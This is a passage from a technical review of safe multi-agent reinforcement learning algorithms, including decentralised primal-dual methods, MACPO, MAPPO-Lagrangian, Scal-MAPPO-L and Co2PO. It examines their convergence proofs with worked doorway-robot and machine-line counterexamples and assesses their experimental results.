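The algorithm also needs a safe policy to start from. With a single limit, the team can find one by minimising the cost as if it were one agent, because the solution can be deterministic. The agents can also divide the search if their transitions are independent and every cost is a sum of individual costs. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that finding a safe start may take a lot of computation when there are several limits that depend on joint behaviour, and the maximum-cut construction shows that it is NP-hard in general. Their guarantee fails if the start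 or a reply is only almost safe, because the process may then stop at an unsafe policy.

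## Learning with information from nearby agents only

The equilibrium algorithm of Alatur and colleagues requires every agent to see the joint state. Ying and colleagues designed theirs for agents that see only the agents within a few links on a communication graph. Each agent trains its own policy and sets its own Lagrange multiplier, and no central computer collects the data. The method relies on agents affecting each other less the farther apart they are.

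### How influence fades with distance

Let d(i,j) be the number of links on the shortest path between agents i and j. Ying and colleagues measure agent j's influence on agent i by

M_ij = the largest possible value of ‖P_i(·|s,a) − P_i(·|s′,a′)‖_1,

where (s,a) and (s′,a′) differ only in agent j's own state and action. The norm adds up the absolute differences between two distributions of agent i's next state. It is 0 if agent j makes no difference and 2 if agent j can change the outcome completely.

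The correlation-decay assumption requires a rate ω > 0 and a number χ < 2/γ such that

Σ_j e^{ω d(i,j)} M_ij ≤ χ for every agent i.

The weights grow exponentially with distance, so the influences must shrink at least as fast. The decay factor per link is φ = e^{−ω}. The threshold 2/γ comes from following a small disturbance through time. At each step, its weighted size is multiplied by at most χ/2, and discounting multiplies its effect by γ. The effects have a finite sum if γχ/2 is below 1, which is the same as χ < 2/γ.

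The sum includes agent i's influence on itself, which makes the condition strict. If an agent's action can decide its own next state, M_ii is 2. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 2.02, so the other agents together may contribute only 0.02.

The line of machines does not satisfy this condition. A middle machine has M_ii = 2, because its own action can decide whether it runs. Its neighbour's state has an influence of 0.4, because that state can change the machine's probability of running from 0.8 to 1. The sum is therefore more than 2.4 for any positive ω, and the assumption can hold only if γ is below 0.83. The test uses γ = 0.99, so the paper's convergence theorems do not cover it.

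However, influence fades along the line. Under the independent policy described earlier, a middle machine chooses action 1 with probability 5/6. If its neighbour is running instead of stopped, its chance of running next rises by 5/6 × 0.2 = 1/6. Over two such links, the effect is 1/36. Truncation can therefore work well even on problems that violate the assumption.

### Local policies and local tables

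Under a κ-hop policy, an agent's action probabilities depend only on the states of agents within κ links. Ying and colleagues bound the cost of this restriction. If the states of agents beyond κ links change an unrestricted policy's action probabilities by at most cφ^κ in total, then cutting them off changes each local occupancy measure by at most

ncφ^κ/(1 − γ)².

This bound is loose. With 20 agents, γ = 0.99, c = 1 and φ = 0.5, it is 200,000 × 0.5^κ, but two occupancy measures cannot differ by more than 200, since each sums to 100. The bound first falls below 200 at κ = 10, when the neighbourhood of an agent in the middle of the line contains the whole team.

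The Q-functions need to be truncated similarly. A truncated Q-function depends only on the states and actions of agents within κ links, with those of all other agents fixed at arbitrary values. On the line, an interior neighbourhood contains 2κ + 1 agents with four state-action pairs each, so the table has 4^(2κ+1) entries, however long the line is. On a square grid, an interior neighbourhood contains 2κ² + 2κ + 1 agents.

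| κ | φ^(2κ) at φ = 0.5 | Agents on a line | Entries | Agents on a grid | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 5 | 1,024 | 13 | 67 million |
| 3 | 0.016 | 7 | 16,384 | 25 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

The second column shows the factor by which the truncation error in the convergence theorems shrinks. On the line, each extra link divides this factor by 4 and multiplies the size of one agent's table by 16. On the grid, one agent's table at κ = 3 is a thousand times larger than the joint table for 20 machines. If every agent is linked to every other, κ = 1 requires the full joint table.

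The factor φ^(2κ) also has a large constant in front of it. The bound on the gradient error for one agent is

(1 + μ_max) M_π c_0 φ^κ/(1 − γ), with c_0 = 2γχM_r/(2 − γχ),

where μ_max is the largest multiplier, M_π bounds the gradient of the log-policy and M_r bounds the shadow rewards. If actions can decide an agent's next state and γ = 0.99, c_0 is at least 198 M_r. The theorems use four times the square of this error for each agent, so with M_π = M_r = 1 the constant exceeds 1.5 billion. At φ = 0.5, κ would have to be at least 16 for the bound to fall below 1.

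The proof also has a gap. The matrix M measures only influence through the transitions, but under a κ-hop policy agents also influence each other by reacting to their neighbours' states. Suppose each machine in a line runs at the next step exactly when it chooses action 1. No machine affects another's transitions, so the assumption holds with a decay factor as small as we like. Let each machine choose action 1 with probability 0.9 if its right-hand neighbour is running and 0.1 if not. A machine's action then shifts the probability that the machine two links to its left is running three steps later by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Truncation at κ = 1 ignores this effect, although the stated bound puts the error arbitrarily close to zero. The argument does work if each agent's policy depends only on its own state.

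### One iteration of the algorithm

Each iteration has three stages. In the first, the critic evaluates the current policies. The team runs them B times for H steps, and each agent records the states and actions in its neighbourhood. Each agent estimates ν_i from its own discounted visits, then uses ν_i to calculate its safety margin g_i and its shadow rewards, which are the derivatives of f_i and g_i. If the utilities are ordinary totals, the agent already knows these rewards and only needs to estimate the margin.

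The shadow reward for an entropy constraint contains −log d(s), which grows without bound as visits to state s approach zero. Entropy therefore violates the paper's smoothness assumption unless the agents keep visiting every state. If a batch of runs missed a state, the estimated shadow reward there would be infinite, so an implementation needs a lower limit on the estimated visits.

The agents then learn their truncated Q-functions by temporal-difference learning. After each step, agent i corrects one entry of its table:

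Q̂_i ← Q̂_i + η_Q [ r_i + γ Q̂_i′ − Q̂_i ],

where r_i is its own shadow reward, η_Q is a step size and Q̂_i′ is the current estimate for the neighbourhood's next states and actions. The bracket compares the old estimate with one that includes the reward just received. Each agent keeps one table for f_i and another for g_i.

The guarantee for this step requires the neighbourhood to reach every combination of states and actions with probability at least σ after a fixed number of steps, whatever the policy and the starting point. σ can be at most one divided by the number of combinations, and the number of steps in the bound grows as 1/σ². Moving from κ = 1 to κ = 3 on the line therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 65,000, even if every combination is equally likely to be reached. The requirement also conflicts with safety, because the robots at the doorway would have to keep trying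 the case in which both enter.

In the second stage, each agent sets its multiplier without any communication:

μ_i ← −η_μ g_i/n, cut off below at 0 and above at a cap μ̄.

This rule sets each agent's multiplier using only the latest violation, v_i = −g_i, whereas the primal-dual methods described earlier add each violation to the old multiplier. The multiplier therefore returns to zero as soon as the agent is safe. While the multipliers are below the cap, the policy update is the same as gradient ascent on the team objective minus a quadratic penalty, (η_μ/2n²) Σ_i v_i², summed over the agents that break their limits.

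The multiplier therefore stays positive only while the constraint is violated. Suppose the doorway robots start with equal entry probabilities and follow exact gradients, with a collision limit of 0.05 and a high cap on the multiplier. They settle at a collision probability of about 0.068 with η_μ = 100 and about 0.052 with η_μ = 1,000. Ying and colleagues choose large values of η_μ, partly because this keeps violations relatively low during training.

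In the third stage, the actor improves the policies. Agents within κ links exchange their new multipliers and the Q-values along the recorded runs. Agent i then moves θ_i in the direction

Σ_t γ^t ∇_{θ_i} log π^i(a_i|s_{N_i}) · (1/n) Σ_{j∈N_i} ( Q̂_{f_j} + μ_j Q̂_{g_j} ),

averaged over the runs, where N_i is the set of agents within κ links of agent i. Leaving out the more distant agents adds no error beyond the truncation of the Q-functions. Their truncated Q-functions do not depend on a_i, and the gradient of log π^i averages to zero over agent i's own actions, so the omitted terms would cancel on average.

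An agent always detects its own violation, because it measures g_i from its own visits. But if the agent causing the violation is more than κ links away, it never receives the multiplier and has no reason to change its behaviour.

### What a stationary point says about safety

Ying and colleagues measure how far a policy and its multipliers are from stationary by

E = X² + Y².

Here X is the largest first-order gain in the Lagrangian from changing the policy parameters by a distance of at most 1, and Y is the largest first-order fall from changing the multipliers by at most 1 while staying between 0 and μ̄. In the exact setting, where the agents know their occupancy measures, truncated Q-functions and truncated gradients, some iteration among the first T satisfies

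E = O(T^(−2/3)) + O(φ^(2κ)).

When the agents have to estimate these quantities from samples, they reach E = O(ε) + O(φ^(2κ)) with high probability. This takes about ε^(−1.5) iterations with about ε^(−2) runs each, or about ε^(−3.5) samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes about 3,200 times as many samples. Because E contains the squares of X and Y, reducing X and Y tenfold takes ten million times as many.

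The theorem guarantees only that at least one iteration comes this close. It does not identify which one, and the last policy of the run may be worse.

The multiplier rule is more informative about safety than E is. In the exact setting, an unsafe agent whose multiplier is below the cap has a violation of nμ_i/η_μ, which is less than nμ̄/η_μ. This bound does not depend on κ, and it shrinks to zero with longer training because the theorem uses an η_μ that grows as T^(1/3).

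At the cap there is no such bound. A larger violation cannot raise the multiplier any further, and Y ignores changes that would take it above μ̄. The doorway shows that this can hide an unsafe policy. Suppose the cap is 1 and both robots enter with probability ¼. The gradient for robot 1 is

½ [ 1 − (2 + μ_1 + μ_2) q ] = ½ [ 1 − 4 × ¼ ] = 0,

and the same holds for robot 2. The collision probability is 0.0625, above the limit of 0.05, but both multipliers are already at the cap. So E is exactly zero at an unsafe policy. The update rule produces these multipliers whenever η_μ is at least 160.

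The paper's assumption about the cap does not exclude this case. It requires only that at least one stationary point have all its multipliers below μ̄. The policy in which one robot always enters and the other always waits meets this requirement because both multipliers are zero. Raising the cap above about 1.24 removes the unsafe point, but a higher cap requires smaller policy steps and increases the bound's truncation error, which is proportional to (1 + μ̄)².

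In other problems, no cap is high enough. Consider the previous section's example, in which a team earns a reward when both agents choose action 0 and their actions must match 90% of the time, but now with this requirement as each agent's own limit. When the multipliers are at the cap μ̄, all policy gradients are zero if both agents choose action 0 with probability μ̄/(1 + 2μ̄). With μ̄ = 10, this probability is 0.476 and the actions match only about half of the time. Raising the cap moves the probability closer to ½, which still gives a match only half of the time. This point is a saddle, so small errors in the gradients would normally push the agents away from it, but a run that passes near it can satisfy the theorem there.

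Chen and colleagues criticise the result because it bounds neither the constraint violation nor the distance from the optimum. They are right about the optimum, since the doorway has a safe stationary point whose average success probability is about a third of the best. They are also right about violations for agents whose multipliers reach the cap. For the other agents, the update rule gives a bound, although the paper does not state it in that form.

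### The experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the algorithm in three environments, the simplest of which is the line of machines. In Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left. Each piston is an agent that can go up, go down or stay still. The researchers changed the game so that each piston sees the heights of nearby pistons, and sees the ball only when it enters the piston's neighbourhood. In the wireless environment, agents send packets to shared access points, and a transmission fails if an access point receives more than one packet at once. There are more agents than access points, so some agents have to give way, as at the doorway.

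The Pistonball test with 20 agents compares two communication radii, κ = 1 and κ = 3, under entropy limits. Learning took fewer iterations with κ = 3, but κ = 1 gave comparable performance. A piston in the interior of the row therefore did about as well with information from three pistons as from seven. The result supports truncation in a game whose influences are mostly local, but it does not test the theory's decay rate, which would require measuring the error at several radii.

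The researchers also compared their method with three baselines based on MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent method that also penalises constraint violations. Their algorithm consistently outperformed both the centralised and the decentralised versions on two problems with ordinary rewards and costs. A centralised learner can use all the information that a local one has, so this result reflects differences between the algorithms and their tuning, not a benefit of having less information.

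Several of the tests provide little evidence about physical safety. The entropy limit in the piston test requires each piston to explore enough, and another constraint keeps policies from being too random. Neither measures collisions or other physical harm. These tests show that the algorithm can handle nonlinear constraints, but not that it can keep cars or robots from hitting one another, especially during training, when exploration can itself cause accidents.

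### Agreeing on a common price

If the limit applies to the team's average cost, there is one multiplier for everyone, but no agent can calculate the violation from its own cost. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, solve this by giving each agent its own copy of the multiplier. At every step, an agent averages its copy with those of its neighbours and then adjusts the result according to its own cost:

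μ_i ← Σ_j w_ij μ_j + η (Ĝ_i − b), kept within fixed bounds,

where w_ij are the averaging weights, Ĝ_i is agent i's estimated average cost, b is the limit and η is a step size.

Suppose the limit on the average cost is 0.15 and two agents have costs of 0.20 and 0. Their average is 0.10, which is below the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier should fall. If the agents did not average their copies of the multiplier, the first agent would keep raising its copy because its own cost is above 0.15. With averaging, the adjustments of +0.05 and −0.15 combine to lower the shared multiplier. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the differences between the copies vanish as the step size shrinks.

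Their agents have more information than those of Ying and colleagues, because every agent observes the joint state and joint action. In the test, five firms choose production levels in a simulated market with a limit on a weighted average of the price. The simulation has a million state-action pairs, but each firm estimates values with a linear formula with only 20 parameters. The firms' multipliers converged to each other and then stabilized, and the constraint violation stayed near zero.

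The theory again depends on the bounds on the multipliers. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the final policy meets the limits if the final multipliers lie strictly inside their permitted range. They also assume that the policies settle at a unique point for each set of multipliers and that this point changes continuously with the multipliers. The doorway with entry limits violates the uniqueness assumption because, when the multipliers are equal, the team can settle on either robot entering alone.

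Their bound on performance loss is too weak to be useful. It includes the sum of the largest permitted multipliers, which is at least 1 for the range they recommend. Since average costs lie between 0 and 1 in their model, the bound does not rule out any policy that meets the limits.

### Policies that depend on the neighbours' parameters

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to a separate limit for each agent, with ordinary rewards and costs. The policies of Ying and colleagues can already use the states of neighbours, although Dai, Wang and colleagues describe them as depending only on the agent's own state. The new element is that an agent's action probabilities also depend on the policy parameters of agents within κ_p links. A car could then take into account both where a nearby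 car is and how it tends to drive.

Each agent needs its neighbours' parameters to act and their multipliers to learn. Dai and colleagues regard both as private information that an attacker might intercept. Agents send states, actions and rewards over one network, and parameters and multipliers over a second network whose links change over time. On the second network, each agent exchanges true values only with its immediate neighbours and keeps estimates for all other agents.

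The agents compute their estimates with a method called push-sum. Each agent divides its current numbers among the agents it can reach and passes on a weight divided in the same way. It then divides the numbers it receives by the weight it receives, which corrects for some agents receiving more messages than others. When an agent changes its true parameters, its neighbours add a correction that keeps the average of the team's working values equal to the true value. The estimates then approach the true values, with an error of order 1/m after m iterations.

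This convergence limits the method's privacy, because by the end of training every agent has accurate estimates of every other agent's parameters and multipliers. Every agent also has to store estimates for the whole network. With 20 agents that have 1,000 parameters each, an agent stores estimates of 20,000 parameters, even if it interacts with only two neighbours.

However, the method needs no tables of Q-values. An agent estimates the value of an action by adding up the rewards and weighted safety credits of agents within κ + 2κ_p links over a run of random length. A run reaches step t with probability γ^(t/2), and the agent weights the reward at that step by another γ^(t/2), so the expected total has the correct discount. At γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 200 steps on average. The information an agent collects grows with the number of nearby agents, but not exponentially, as tables do.

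The truncation error is of order γ^((κ+1)/κ_p). In this model, influence can cross only about κ_p links per step, so distant agents affect an agent's rewards only after a delay, when discounting has reduced the weight of those rewards. The matrix M misses influence that passes through the policies, but this argument covers it. However, discounting alone shrinks the error slowly as the radius κ grows. With κ_p = 1, reducing the factor to 0.1 requires a radius of 21 links at γ = 0.9 and 229 links at γ = 0.99.

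Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within ε of a first-order stationary point, apart from the truncation error, in exp(1/ε) iterations. This is about 22,000 iterations at ε = 0.1 and almost 500 million at ε = 0.05. Ying and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of iterations proportional to ε^(−1.5), which less than triples when ε is halved. The difference arises because Dai and colleagues shrink the step sizes as 1/m at iteration m, so the total distance that the parameters can move grows only with the logarithm of the number of iterations.

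## Central training with a separate policy for each agent

With the collision limit of 0.05 at the doorway, either robot could safely raise its entry probability from 0.1 to 0.5 if the other stayed at 0.1, but they would exceed the limit if both did so. Agents that learn at the same time face this danger at every update.

Gu and colleagues designed two algorithms to prevent this, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both assume a shared team reward and own-action costs, and both use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central learner collects the whole team's data and trains critics, which are neural networks that estimate expected totals from the joint state. Each agent also has its own policy network, called an actor, which is the only network it needs after training.

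### Updating in sequence

The same problem arises with the reward. If the team earns 1 when exactly one robot enters, and each robot enters with probability 0.1, the expected reward is 0.18. If robot 1 enters, the expected reward rises to 0.9, because robot 2 waits 90% of the time. The advantage of entering is therefore 0.72 for each robot. Adding the two advantages gives an estimated gain of 1.44 if both enter, but the team then earns nothing, so the true joint advantage is −0.18.

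Gu and colleagues avoid this error with the multi-agent advantage decomposition, a lemma they take from Kuba and colleagues. It places the agents in an order and measures each agent's advantage given the actions of those before it:

A(s,a) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n).

The term A_h is the change in the expected total when agent h takes action a_h instead of following its policy. The agents before h have already committed to their actions, and the agents after it still follow their policies. At the doorway, robot 1's advantage remains 0.72. Once robot 1 has committed to entering, the expected total is 0.9 if robot 2 follows its current policy and 0 if it enters too, so robot 2's advantage is −0.9. The two advantages add up to −0.18, which is the joint advantage of both robots entering.

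The identity holds for every reward because each term starts from the total where the previous one ended. The method of Chen and colleagues lacks this property, which is why its guarantee includes an advantage gap.

To use the decomposition, the agents update one after another in a random order. Each agent improves its policy against the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. Without safety limits or step-size limits, robot 1 would raise its probability of entering from 0.1 to 1. Robot 2 would then lower its probability to 0, because entering would cause a collision, and the team would reach the best policy in one round. If both updated at once, both would always enter and earn nothing.

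### Limiting the size of a step

The agents have to evaluate a new policy using data they collected under the old one. They use a surrogate reward, which averages the advantages over the states that the old policies visit but takes the action probabilities from the new policy. The surrogate does not account for the different states that a new policy leads to. The resulting error is small if the policy changes little, so the algorithm keeps each new policy inside a trust region around the old one.

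The measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows roughly with the square of a small change. Let D_h be agent h's largest divergence in any state. Agent h chooses the new policy that maximises

(surrogate reward) − K D_h, where K = 4γ max|A|/(1 − γ)²

and max|A| is the largest advantage in absolute value. This penalty covers the worst error that the surrogate could make.

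For the costs, Gu and colleagues state a similar bound:

new cost of agent i ≤ old cost + surrogate cost of agent i + K_i (D_1 + … + D_n),

where K_i is the same expression with the largest cost advantage. The surrogate cost depends only on agent i's own new policy, and the changes of all other agents enter only through the last term. An agent's update therefore has to satisfy two conditions. The bound on its own cost must stay within its limit, and its divergence must not exceed a radius δ_h. For the agent that updates first, the radius is the smallest value of (limit − current cost)/K_i among the other agents. Later agents get a smaller radius, because earlier updates have used up some of the slack.

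These steps are very small. At the doorway with γ = 0.9, K is about 295, and the best first step for robot 1 raises its entry probability from 0.1 to 0.1002. With γ = 0.99, the increase is about 0.000002. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² allows for errors that build up over a long run, even though the robots make only one decision.

### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

Gu and colleagues state a theorem that the expected team reward never falls from one iteration to the next and that every agent stays within its limits at every iteration. The theorem assumes that the team starts from a feasible policy, that the advantages are exact for all states and actions, that the maximisation problems are solved exactly, and that each cost depends only on the joint state and the agent's own action.

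The claim about reward follows from the decomposition whenever the current policy is feasible, but the claim about safety does not follow, because the bound on the costs is wrong. Even if an agent's immediate cost depends only on its own action, its later costs depend on what the other agents do now, since their actions help determine the next state. The surrogate cost leaves this out because it averages over the other agents' old policies.

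If only robot 2 changes its policy, robot 1's surrogate cost is zero, but its collision probability rises in proportion to the change in q. The correction term grows only with the square of the change, so it is too small to cover the rise when the change is small. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the entry probabilities are 0.1, and the robots' next state records a collision, as before. If q rises by 0.0002, robot 1's expected cost rises by 0.000018, but the bound on that increase is only 0.0000065.

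The algorithm can therefore break a limit. Suppose that only robot 1 has a limit and that robot 2 updates first. Robot 2's best step raises robot 1's cost by more than twice the amount that the algorithm compares with robot 1's slack. If the slack lies between that amount and the actual increase, the algorithm accepts the step and robot 1 exceeds its limit. The excess in this example is at most about 0.00001 because the steps are short, but the theorem rules out any excess.

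The decomposition could fix this problem if the algorithm applied it to each cost as well as to the reward, measuring in sequence how every agent's new policy affects that cost. Each agent would then have to check its update against everyone's costs. In a team of 20 with one limit each, each agent's update would need 20 checks instead of one.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the final policy is good. When two agents have no slack left, every radius is zero and no agent can change its policy, even to become safer. The doorway robots are stuck this way at p = q ≈ 0.224, the poor stationary point described earlier.

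### MACPO in practice

Checking the divergence in every state is infeasible in a large problem, so the practical version of MACPO limits the average divergence over the states in the data, with a fixed threshold of 0.0065 in most of the experiments. It uses linear approximations of the reward and the costs and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, which gives each agent a small problem with a known solution. The algorithm then shortens the step until the policy improves on the sampled data and stays within the agent's limits. If the resulting policy is still unsafe, MACPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. Each actor also has less information than in the theory, since it receives only its own observations instead of the joint state.

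The practical version therefore approximates both the advantages and the solutions. It also drops the requirement of a feasible start, because Gu and colleagues let the agents begin with unsafe policies. It omits the radius δ_h, which was meant to protect the other agents, so each agent checks only its own limit, using the policies from before the current round.

As a result, the doorway failure returns on a smaller scale. Suppose both robots enter with probability 0.21, and so collide with probability 0.044. Each robot checks its new policy against the other's old one and concludes that it can raise its probability of entering to 0.05/0.21, or about 0.238. This change is within the trust region, so both robots make it, and the collision probability becomes 0.057. In the next round, each robot has to lower its probability to 0.05/0.238 = 0.21, and the cycle starts again. Updating the robots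 in sequence doesn't prevent this, because MACPO uses the earlier agents' new policies only when it estimates the reward.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises violations instead of checking each policy update against a limit. Each agent i has a multiplier μ_i for its own cost and maximises its reward advantage minus μ_i times its cost advantage.

Clipping, a simpler method, replaces the trust region. Once an action's probability has risen or fallen by 20% in one round, moving it further in the same direction does not increase the objective. For example, if a robot enters with probability 0.1, the objective does not increase further when that probability goes above 0.12. Clipping needs only first derivatives, while MACPO also needs second derivatives of the divergence. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the matrix of second derivatives has 100 million entries.

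MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises each agent only for its own costs. In the doorway example, the full gradient penalises robot 1 by μ_1 + μ_2 for each collision, but MAPPO-Lagrangian penalises it by only μ_1. An agent that endangers others but not itself receives no penalty, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. The practical version of MACPO has the same weakness.

The starting value of the multipliers is not entirely clear. In the pseudocode, they restart from zero whenever an agent updates its policy, then rise in five steps at a rate of 0.001. But the list of settings includes a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, so the tested program may have started from that value.

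### Tests on simulated robots

For their experiments, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in a physics simulator. Each robot's body is divided among several agents, which have to move it forward together while avoiding walls or bombs that move.

| Robot | Number of agents | Cost of 1 per step | Limit for MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Within 1.8 m of a wall, or fallen over | 0.2 |
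| ManyAgent Ant | 2, 3 or 6 | Within 1.8 m of a wall, or fallen over | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2, 3 or 6 | Within 9 m of a bomb | 5 |

The researchers also tested the algorithms on two robot arms that insert a peg into a hole, with a cost when the peg enters an unsafe area. The benchmark divides the arms among as few as two or as many as 14 agents.

The experiments compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore costs. In IPPO, the agents learn independently; MAPPO adds a central critic; and HAPPO also updates the agents in sequence. Each result covers five runs with different random seeds. Both safe methods started from unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero, while the other three continued to violate the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward, and it beat the unconstrained MAPPO on the harder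 Ant tasks. HAPPO, which was unsafe, earned or tied for the highest reward on every task.

These results show that the two methods can learn to respect a limit, but not that updating in sequence is the reason. Showing that would require comparing the methods with a safe method whose agents update all at once. The main tasks also don't test whether agents can respect separate limits, because the agents control parts of the same body and all incur the same cost when the robot comes too close to a wall. An agent that lowers its own cost therefore lowers everyone's, so it doesn't matter that each agent accounts only for its own. The costs also depend on the robot's position after all the agents have acted, so they do not have the form that the theorem requires.

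### The central critic as the team grows

A central critic avoids the exponentially large tables of a joint planner. For the line of 20 machines, its input is 20 numbers. It does not need to list the joint actions, because the algorithm estimates advantages by comparing the rewards in the recorded runs with the critic's predictions. But the 20 inputs have about a million possible combinations, and the critic has to make good predictions for many that do not appear in the recorded runs.

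Training also requires collecting every agent's state in one place at every step, and a separate cost critic for each safety limit. The agents must update one at a time, because each update uses the results of the previous ones. With 20 agents, a round takes 20 successive updates, however many processors are available.

Updating in sequence also makes the estimates noisier. The data come from the old policies, so the algorithm corrects for each earlier agent's update by multiplying the advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of that agent's action. For the last of 20 agents, the advantage is multiplied by 19 ratios. If each ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, their product can be anywhere from 0.014 to 32, so a few samples may dominate the estimate.

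Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that central value functions limit these methods to small teams with fast communication and plenty of computing power. Their algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, keeps the sequential updates but replaces the joint advantage with a truncated one that uses only information from within κ links of each agent. The truncation relies on the assumption, also made by Ying and colleagues, that influence fades with distance. Each agent's objective includes the trust-region error and the truncation error. Zhang and colleagues state that an agent can then improve the team's reward and keep to the safety limits without information from the whole team.

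In tests on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Zhang and colleagues found that performance improved considerably once κ reached 3, and that Scal-MAPPO-L then came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian or beat it in some environments. This is weak evidence for truncation because the teams are small. For example, one task is the Ant with four agents. In any connected graph of four agents, each agent is at most three links from every other, so κ = 3 excludes no one.

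Graph neural networks are another way to use local information. They process messages from all neighbours with the same small network, so the number of parameters need not grow with the number of agents.

### Messages when danger is near

Patel and Truong's method, Co2PO, keeps the central critics but lets the agents exchange messages while they act. Each agent has a hazard predictor, which uses the agent's own observations to estimate the probability that it will soon incur a cost. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard, containing a summary of its state, a learned description of its intentions, the predicted risk and a signal that it is willing to yield. Every other agent reads up to three messages, from the agents whose states are most similar to its own. At the doorway, if robot 2 signalled that it would yield, robot 1 could enter safely.

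During training, the hazard predictor learns from recorded runs in which each step is labeled by whether a cost followed within the next few steps. The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents write about 5% of the time, and the objective includes a small penalty for writing. The rest of the method resembles MAPPO-Lagrangian, with a multiplier for the team's cost.

Patel and Truong compared Co2PO with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, MAPPO and HAPPO on seven tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In four of the tasks, the agents jointly control a running robot. The first two numeric columns of the table give averages over these four tasks, and the other two give the range across tasks.

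| Method | Best return within the limit | Final cost | Highest average cost in training | Test episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 0–27 | 0–1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 3–4 | 0% |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 126–154 | 29–45% |
| HAPPO (no limit) | 1,023 | 536 | 494–838 | 54–82% |

MACPO, the method with the stronger theory, earned less than half as much reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian. It was far too cautious on three of the four tasks, where it used at most 6% of the permitted cost. On the fourth, which had six agents, it finished with a cost of 25.3, slightly above the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit throughout, but also left more than 90% of the permitted cost unused.

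Co2PO's best safe policies earned about 7% more reward than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its training was much more dangerous. Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to find its first policy within the limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian had one at the first test, after 16,000 steps. Patel and Truong acknowledge that this may rule out Co2PO for some real systems. The early violations matter less for a robot that trains in a simulator before it is put into service.

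The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Co2PO's actors had a learning rate more than five times as high as those of MAPPO-Lagrangian. But the messages do seem to matter. Without the blackboard, Co2PO's return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on another, which erased its advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian, whose returns were 1,904 and 1,374. Writing to the blackboard at every step was worse than writing only when the predictor flagged a risk. When the researchers stopped training the predictor on the hazard labels, the return on the second task fell to 566 and the final cost rose above the limit.

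Labels that covered more future steps also helped. On the running tasks, the average final cost fell from 19.3 with labels for only the current step to 9.4 with labels for the next eight steps, and the reward rose by about 2%. The main results match those for three-step labels, although the list of settings gives eight steps.

In the other three tasks, ants have to reach goals in a shared space, and the agents can get in each other's way much as they do at the doorway. No method incurred any safety costs in the easiest version, where HAPPO earned the highest reward, 13, compared with 10 for Co2PO, 7.1 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.7 for MACPO.

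In the two harder versions, every method exceeded the limit in every test episode. In the easier of the two, the final cost was 76 for MACPO, 56 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 79 for Co2PO. HAPPO, which ignores the limit, had the lowest cost, 47, and the highest return. Patel and Truong suggest that the agents need training signals that capture delayed effects, such as a conflict that one agent avoids by yielding early. They have not yet tested Co2PO on large teams, where the blackboard may need compressed messages or rules about which agents read what.

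## Electricity users linked only by a shared grid limit

In some teams, no agent affects another's state. If one building charges its battery, the battery next door doesn't change, but both buildings draw on the same grid, which has limited capacity. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies this case with agents that manage the electricity use of separate buildings.

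Each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and each agent acts on its own state alone. If R_i(π^i) is agent i's average reward per step and U_i(π^i) its average consumption, the problem is

maximise Σ_i R_i(π^i) subject to Σ_i U_i(π^i) ≤ d.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) calls such agents weakly coupled, because they interact only through the shared resources. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) describes the model as a separate CMDP for each agent, except that the agents share resource bounds.

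### What separate dynamics remove

The table compares three situations for 20 agents with two states and two actions each.

| Dynamics | Limits | Problem to solve | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | One per agent | 20 independent CMDPs | 4 in each of 20 programs |
| Separate | One shared limit | 20 CMDPs linked by a common price | 80 in one program |
| Coupled | Either kind | The full team problem | 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12 |

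Because the agents have separate dynamics, agent i's flow constraints involve only its local occupancy measure ν_i. The second program therefore needs only the 20 local measures, each with four entries. It has 40 flow constraints and one more constraint for the shared limit.

The electricity users' problem has a convex feasible set. Each agent can average its own visit frequencies under two policies, and because total consumption is a sum over agents, the team's expected consumption is then the average of the two totals. This holds whether or not the agents' random choices coincide, unlike in the doorway example, where a collision happens only if both robots enter at the same time. The problem is a linear program, so the duality gap is zero.

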